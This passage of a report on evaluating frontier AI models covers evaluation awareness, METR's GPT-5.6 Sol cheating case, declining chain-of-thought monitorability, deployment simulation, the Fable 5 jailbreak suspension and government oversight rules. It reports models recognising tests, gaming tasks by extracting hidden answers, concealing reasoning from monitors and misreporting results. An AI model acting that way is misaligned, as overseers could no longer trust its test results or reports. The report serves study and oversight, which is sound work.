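| The same, but the developer bears half the harm and ignores the rest | 7.4% | $3.5 million | Release |

The developer should wait if it has no quick test, but a quick test it can trust lets it avoid an unnecessary delay. In this example, waiting becomes worthwhile again once the model recognises more than about 35% of the tests as tests.

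Competition gives developers more reason to act like the developer in the last row, which would release the model after a pass on either version of the quick test. Learning that the test had become less reliable wouldn't change that developer's decision.

The rule assumes that the developer can fix any flaw it finds without effort or expense, that false alarms from the slower test have no downside, and that the two tests err independently. All three assumptions tend to make waiting look better than it is. False alarms, for example, take time to investigate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports a worse score than the previous model's on a test for hateful content. Staff traced this to translation requests, which didn't break OpenAI's rules.

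The decision can depend on the assumption that the two tests are independent. If a model recognises that it is being tested in both cases, the slower test will tend to miss the same flaws as the quick one. If the slower test would catch only half of the remaining flaws, the figure in the third row falls from $7.1 million to $3.7 million, and waiting is no longer worth the cost. The developer would do better to find a different kind of test or to limit who gets access.

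A large enough harm can justify waiting even after a very good quick test. If a flaw could do $10 billion of harm, a 0.1% chance that one remains would justify the $6 million delay. To reduce the chance from 10% to 0.1%, the quick test would have to catch more than 99% of flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of tests that follows similar logic, though developers may run some in parallel. Developers first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. If the new model isn't clearly weaker, they test it on particular skills that experts think a novice would need help with to build a weapon. If the model can provide that help, they may simulate much of the attack, for example in a trial with human participants. The later tests take longer but give stronger evidence, so developers need them mainly when the quicker ones leave too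 much doubt.

### Models that recognise tests

The catch rates above are invented, and developers rarely know the real ones. But there is evidence that some common tests now deserve less trust. One reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a sharp rise in evaluation awareness during the training of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives figures for part of the training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The model was given alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on tests of this kind.

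The researchers also measured a broader behavior they call *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task. It increased in both ability and alignment tests, even in some where the model's reasoning didn't get longer. Later training didn't always remove it. On an impossible coding task, metagaming appeared in 62.1% of the model's responses before safety training and 58.3% of the released version's responses.

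In many of the tests, the model reasoned more about grading but misbehaved as often as before, or more often, so the rise to 20.6% doesn't mean that a fifth of the results were wrong. The researchers did find that the released o3's remarks about being in a test affected how often it misbehaved. But even if the model had behaved perfectly in every test it recognised, a recognition rate of 20.6% would lower the catch rate in the worked example only from 70% to about 56%. The chance of a flaw after a pass would then be 5.2%, and releasing the model would still be the better choice.

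The true recognition rate could be higher because the researchers could count only what the model wrote down. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses before safety training to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write about grading. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

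More recently, the news site Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples in Apollo's tests, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is also hard to interpret, because the newer model may have recognised fewer tests or may have written about them less often.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, describes several remedies. Developers can make tests resemble real use, limit what models learn about tests during training, or try to suppress models' awareness that they are being tested. A commenter on a forum post by Igor Ivanov argues that developers couldn't suppress this awareness in their most advanced models without also making them less capable. It would then be hard to know whether the altered model's behaviour was a good guide to the original's.

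### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR doubted its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. On METR's usual test, which measures how long a software task a model can complete, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

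METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A developer with a 24-hour threshold could put the model above or below it just by choosing how to score the cheating. More generally, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says that if a model solves a task in a way the testers didn't intend, they may not be measuring what they think they are, even if the model followed the letter of its instructions.

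METR could still judge GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities even though the three figures came from an unreliable test. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other test scores OpenAI had shared that the model wasn't far ahead of other leading models and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This approach was reasonable, but it made METR's conclusion depend more on OpenAI's own results, and so on trust in OpenAI as a tester.

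METR also found some of the misbehaviour reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were obvious enough for OpenAI to notice, which suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

About ten weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which never went beyond its authorised target in the test based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at working out what testers want. METR argues that ordinary pre-release tests can't show which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, such as embedded evaluators might have.

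### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers often use one AI model to search another's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, for signs of deception. This became harder with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's system card reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, according to Gizmodo. In one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its written reasoning disproportionately. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was core to the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now".

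Astra's design may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which some of its reasoning never appears in ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers objected that the first news report about this had caused undue alarm, and said the company had placed limits on the technique.

The decline appeared mostly in adversarial tests and doesn't show that Astra hides its intentions in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign that the model concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that any evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

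Weaker monitoring still affects whether a developer should wait. Testers who rely on written reasoning will catch fewer flaws, so a pass leaves a higher chance that one remains. A company may also take longer to notice a flaw after release, giving the flaw more time to cause harm. If that doubled the harm in the worked example to $200 million, waiting would prevent $6.8 million of expected harm even after a pass on the better quick test, so the developer should wait.

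### Checking quick tests against real use

A developer can estimate a test's catch rate only by comparing past results with what happened later. Suppose the quick test had flagged seven of ten earlier models that later turned out to have serious flaws. The estimated catch rate would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 93%, so the developer couldn't tell whether to release or wait. If the test had flagged 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%, and the developer could release with more confidence.

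Developers can check forecasts of common misbehaviour against real conversations, though none is likely to have 100 flawed models to learn from. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described evaluations based on real user traffic, and in June 2026 they published a more thorough study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). They took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

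The table gives some of their results, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
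| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking": using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, but it became about three times as common. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

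OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several models. It also compares the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. This suggests that the prompts are a poor guide to whether misbehaviour will become more common, though they may still be useful for finding weaknesses, since OpenAI chose them to put models under stress.

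The statistical tests the researchers planned in advance were less favourable. They had expected the simulation to predict better than a forecast of no change, but overall it didn't. It did predict better than the difficult prompts, but they corrected that analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmed. They had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. Their pre-release forecasts weren't better than either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

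The simulation deals more convincingly with evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. The model may notice less during an ordinary task, when it isn't asked whether it is being tested.

Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and online services that keep changing. The researchers had another AI model imitate these, using about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. In the most realistic setup, a judge model shown pairs of real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before GPT-5.5 was released, these simulations indicated that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

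Deployment simulation can't replace slower tests for rare, severe harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and even a sample with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones, as the 3/n bound shows. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase didn't materially change the model's overall risk. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5, already in use, and found that the results differed from real conversations by a median factor of 1.2. This suggests that the simulation was realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast made before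 a release.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since making them. A company that keeps improving a test can lose the track record that gave people reason to trust the test. OpenAI could reduce this problem by running the old and new methods side by side for one release. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

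Outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation without the developer's private data. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An independent group could therefore detect when a developer greatly understated a common problem, but probably not a slight understatement.

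Developers can also build tests from known failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is a good reason to trust them to some degree. Barez's warning about training a model on the tests that revealed a problem also applies here.

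### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have long used quick substitutes for slow evidence. Under its accelerated approval programme, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug based on a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the early measure might be whether tumours shrink, and the real benefit a longer or better life. The manufacturer is then expected to confirm the benefit in further trials. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

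*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (JAMA, 2024), covers 46 accelerated approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Trials had confirmed a benefit to patients in 20 of these cases (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. The drugs without a confirmed benefit may still have helped patients. But the early measure had let drugs reach patients years before anyone knew whether they helped, and in many cases this was still unknown.

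AI developers face a similar risk if they rely on a quick test and never check it against later outcomes. But the comparison fails in important ways. A drug stays the same during its trials, whereas AI companies had replaced every model in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues by the time its results came out. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a tumour can't do during a scan. And people who take an unproven cancer drug have the disease and may benefit from the treatment, while an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it.

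For common behaviour, AI developers can check their forecasts much faster than drug companies can. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour between 7 and 21 days after its release. Developers can't check forecasts of the most severe risks this way, because they can't wait for a biological attack to find out whether their test for biological risks worked.

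## How governments use evaluation results

A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. Neither the US nor the European Union requires a similar approval for general-purpose AI models. Governments use evaluation results in four other ways:

- *Advice.* Government experts test a model before release and tell the developer what they found. The developer decides what to do.
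- *Required documents.* The developer has to record its tests and its reasoning, usually by the day of release, and publish them or give them to a regulator.
- *Incident reports.* The developer has to tell an authority about a serious event within a set time, which ranges from 24 hours to 15 days.
- *Orders.* A government makes a developer restrict or withdraw a model. US officials did this in June 2026, three days after a launch.

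A government order changes who can use a model as soon as it takes effect. Advice, documents and incident reports only inform people who may then act, so a worrying result can appear in all of them without affecting a release.

### Testing before release

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

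Developers often provide CAISI with model versions that have weaker safeguards or none, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Testers therefore need a second round with the safeguards on to learn how hard they are to bypass. The agreements allow tests after release and in classified settings, where experts from other agencies can take part.

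CAISI can't stop a release. Its agreements are voluntary, and as of May, Congress hadn't passed any of the bills that would give it a permanent legal basis. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, and that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Such political pressure gives outsiders a reason to doubt CAISI's findings.

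### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a more formal scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design it, which made the deadline 1 August. The scheme has three parts:

1. The government measures a model's hacking abilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
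2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so they may end well before the public launch. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, partners could have it on 1 October, and the public perhaps in November. Officials would then have a month to test the model before partners received it, and a few more weeks to raise concerns before the public launch.

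Developers can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing such a model. The scheme sets when officials see a model, but it does not specify which results would delay a launch or what should happen if the results alarm officials.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can confirm newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. That could help software owners fix flaws sooner after a model finds them. The clearinghouse doesn't deal with weaknesses in the model's own safeguards, which caused a dispute ten days after Trump signed the order.

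### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the government's scheme was due. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

In the weeks before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

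Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, found a way to bypass some of the model's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The White House asked the NSA to check, and the NSA concluded that users could remove the model's safeguards.

eWeek reported that the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and demanded that it disable both models within about an hour and a half. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

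The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A company that could do so might have kept its American customers, although the security concern would have applied to some of them too.

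Anthropic's representatives met Commerce Department officials and CAISI researchers in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations. Bove puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

If Amazon's researchers found the bypass after the launch, the government acted on their finding within three days. By comparison, OpenAI took eight weeks to contain its agents after a team first noticed warnings. But officials acted before they and Anthropic had agreed on how serious the problem was, and the two sides spent much of the suspension settling that question.

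### The dispute over severity

The government's case rested on what could happen if the safeguards failed. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass gave the public those abilities, attackers could have started using them the same day. On 22 June, intelligence agencies from the US and four allies warned that AI could overwhelm government and business defences within months (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*).

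David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration had acted reluctantly. He claimed that Amodei had played down the problem and refused to fix it.

Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks.

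Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

These tests are strong evidence that Fable 5's answers in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have let attackers do, because strong and weak models can both complete an easy task. A better test would use the bypass on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't said whether it ran that test.

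The NSA's reported conclusion and Anthropic's could both be true. Users may have bypassed a protection but received only routine help. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says the bypass let through only requests within that margin. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed that the jailbreak was minor but acknowledged knowing little about the specifics.

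Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the technique. The company says the filter stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the technique may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers a single technique. If one attempt in 100 got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring should make that harder, since many blocked requests from one account are easy to notice. The figure doesn't show how well the filter handles techniques nobody has reported yet.

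The new filter refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic hasn't published how often this happens, but even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99 of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each malicious one it catches.

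By Anthropic's account, its customers lost the model for 19 days and got back a slightly less useful one because of a bypass that posed little danger. By the government's account, a short interruption led to a repair that Anthropic had refused to make. Neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell which account is right.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies rate flaws with a common system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but in June AI companies had no equivalent for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need standard severity ratings for any security problem they can never fully solve, so they know which cases to deal with first.

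In July, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- *Capability gain.* How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth.* How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- *Ease of weaponisation.* How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
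- *Discoverability.* How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models gave the same results as the Fable 5 bypass, so the bypass would have scored zero on capability gain. If the bypass instead exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, it would have scored near the top. Using the scale wouldn't have settled which was true, but it would have focused both sides on a question they could test within hours, by giving other models the same task and then trying the bypass on harder tasks.

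The scale could also have made a milder response easier to justify. For a medium score, officials could have asked for a new filter within a week, reserving immediate suspension for a critical score. Anthropic's proposal commits the company to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. Governments would still have to decide what to do at each level.

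Anthropic's interests are a reason for caution about the scale, because it drafted the scale just after losing its main product to an order it disagreed with, and the rule about zero capability gain supports its side of that dispute. An outside body should therefore do the scoring when a developer and a government disagree.

A harder problem is that the baseline moves. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. That score makes sense for a flaw that people have had years to repair. But if several companies release models with weak safeguards, those models' abilities become part of the baseline too, and each new jailbreak looks less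 serious than it would have a year earlier.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it uses almost the same four questions, each scored from zero to three. Two measure severity and two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. A score of three for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in an attack as one with no safeguards. A score of zero means that companies should deal with the jailbreak through their ordinary policies, though it may still be harmful.

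The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then. In early December, almost six months after the Fable 5 order, a government that received a similar report would still have had no agreed standard for judging it.

### What happened to the government's scheme

By the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI was holding back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and planned to release them in stages. Techzine thought what happened to Anthropic had alarmed the company. If that is right, the order against Anthropic slowed OpenAI's release a month before the voluntary scheme was due to be in place.

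The scheme has become harder to call voluntary in practice. The executive order doesn't require government review before release, but eWeek reported that the White House had signalled that future models above current levels of performance must go through it. Developers have also seen officials shut down a rival's product in an afternoon, which gives them a strong reason to let the government see their next models early.

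On 30 June, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its technical staff helping the testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research. Early access gives the government a chance to find a problem like Amazon's before launch.

An official said in early August that the Trump administration had finished its framework for testing AI models (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). As of 10 September, it still hadn't published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

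There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to do well on published tests and attackers could learn from them which abilities matter most. That reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, because publishing how long a review takes, who decides and how a developer can challenge a finding would give attackers very little. It would also let companies know what to plan for.

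Secrecy also affects competition, because large companies that have read the rules can prepare for a review while smaller ones have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out developers of open-source models, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. In October, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the government should base its approach on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

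In December, officials also set dates with the companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates concern auditors and board committees, and don't provide the missing details of testing before release.

### Reports and powers in the European Union

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relies much more on documents. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". By default, this group includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

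A Code of Practice published in 2025 turns the EU AI Act's general duties into specific steps and deadlines. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way. The Code has also influenced how companies write their policies. METR (2025) published an example safety framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, and the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites both the Code and California's law.

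Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time. The AI Office may therefore receive important details as late as three weeks after launch, and it has no duty to approve the report before then.

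The developer must update the report if it has reason to think its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must generally also update the report at least every six months. The first duty matters more for how quickly results are acted on, because a serious jailbreak could trigger an update straight away, but only if the developer recognises that the jailbreak weakens its argument.

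The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a specific risk, which may lead to an investigation.

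A European order would have a different legal basis from the one against Fable 5. The Act sets out the powers in advance, ties them to evidence of risk and lets the Commission discuss a solution with the developer before demanding one. After the US order, Anthropic said that it supported giving governments the power to block unsafe releases through roughly this kind of process. The European process is likely to be slower, because a regulator that requests documents, runs tests and holds discussions will rarely act within three days. The powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so there was little evidence of how fast the Commission would act in an emergency.

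### State laws in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement is unusual because most rules apply only once a model reaches customers.

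New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers much less time to report an incident than California usually does. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The table compares the states' deadlines for reporting incidents with those in the EU Code.

| Rule | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
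| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

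Reporting deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If each rule covered the case, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's deadline, 25 July under the EU's deadline for cybersecurity breaches and 4 August under California's 15-day rule. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI respond sooner to the message board that a team noticed in May or the alert in June, because staff saw that activity but didn't treat it as a serious incident. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can even discourage it from looking closely, since it has nothing to report until it finds something.

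California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and would exclude many near-misses that companies could learn from. Most of its categories require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

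*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Which rules can take in a fast signal

Suppose that on 3 March an outside researcher finds an easy way to bypass the filter that blocks hacking requests on a model already on the market. Nobody has used the bypass to cause harm. Different governments would learn of the finding at very different times.

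| Route | What would start it | When it could affect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by CAISI | The researcher or developer tells the centre | Within days, if the developer chooses to act |
| US export controls | Officials judge the finding a threat to national security | The same day |
| EU Model Report | The developer accepts that its safety argument no longer holds | When it completes an update; otherwise possibly at the next six-month update |
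| EU Commission powers | An alert from the scientific panel or the Commission's own concern | After an investigation |
| Incident rules in California and New York | The finding counts as a safety incident | Possibly never, because nobody has been harmed |
| California's published reports | The developer releases a new or substantially changed model | At that release |
| Illinois's audits | The annual audit, from 2028 | Up to a year later |

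The US government can act fastest through CAISI, which can advise a developer but can't require a repair, or through an export-control order, which can remove a model from the whole market before anyone has measured the danger. These are also its weakest and strongest options. Officials who think a developer is ignoring good advice have little to use besides an export-control order. A law could add a middle step, such as letting officials order a developer to fix a jailbreak of a given severity within a week and suspend the model only if the developer fails to do so.

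Periodic reports are too slow for the March finding but better suited to evidence of longer-term patterns. An auditor who reads a year of test results and incident logs could find patterns that a single jailbreak doesn't reveal, such as filters getting weaker with each new model or staff regularly dismissing warnings. Annual audits could also check whether the company had dealt with the faster reports it received during the year, which would give its staff a reason to record them.

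## How organisations that deploy models use evaluation results

Deployers make many of the decisions about where an AI model is used and what it may do. For example, a bank that wants to use a model to answer customers' questions has to decide whether the developer's test results are good enough for that job.

### Why a developer's result may not settle the question

A developer tests a model for many uses. A deployer then adds its own instructions, data, tools and users, and any of these can change what the model does. Suppose a bank tells the model to settle complaints without involving staff, connects it to customers' records and lets it issue refunds. A model that did little harm as a chatbot can now give away money or reveal one customer's details to another. Some customers will also lie to get a refund, in ways the developer's testers may not have tried.

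An accurate average failure rate can still mislead a bank that uses a model for only one task. Suppose the model makes false promises in 0.2% of the developer's test conversations, and all of those failures are in conversations about refunds, which make up 2% of the test. The failure rate for refunds is then 10%, so a bank that uses the model only for refunds should expect a rate 50 times the published one. The bank can't work this out from a system card that gives only the overall rate.

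### The deployer's choices

The bank can accept the developer's report, run its own tests, stay on a version it has already tested, limit what the model may do, or stop using it.

The bank can reasonably accept the report when mistakes would do little harm, as in drafting notes of internal meetings. For refunds, it should run its own tests. For example, it could have the model answer old complaints, much as Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations. If the model handles 300 of them without a failure, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about 1%. At 50,000 refund conversations a year, that could still mean up to about 500 failures.

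Requiring staff to approve every refund above $50 may be cheaper for the bank than more testing. It also limits the loss from each failure, including failures that no test would have found.

Staying on a fixed version keeps the bank's test results useful for longer, but the developer can still change the filters around the model. Claude Fable 5's new filter passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a company that tested only Fable 5 in June could get answers in July from a model it had never tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users see a notification when this happens.

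For a bank that uses a model to handle complaints, stopping is hardest once customers and staff depend on the model. The bank can make it easier by deciding beforehand which evaluation results would make it stop, and by keeping another way to handle complaints.

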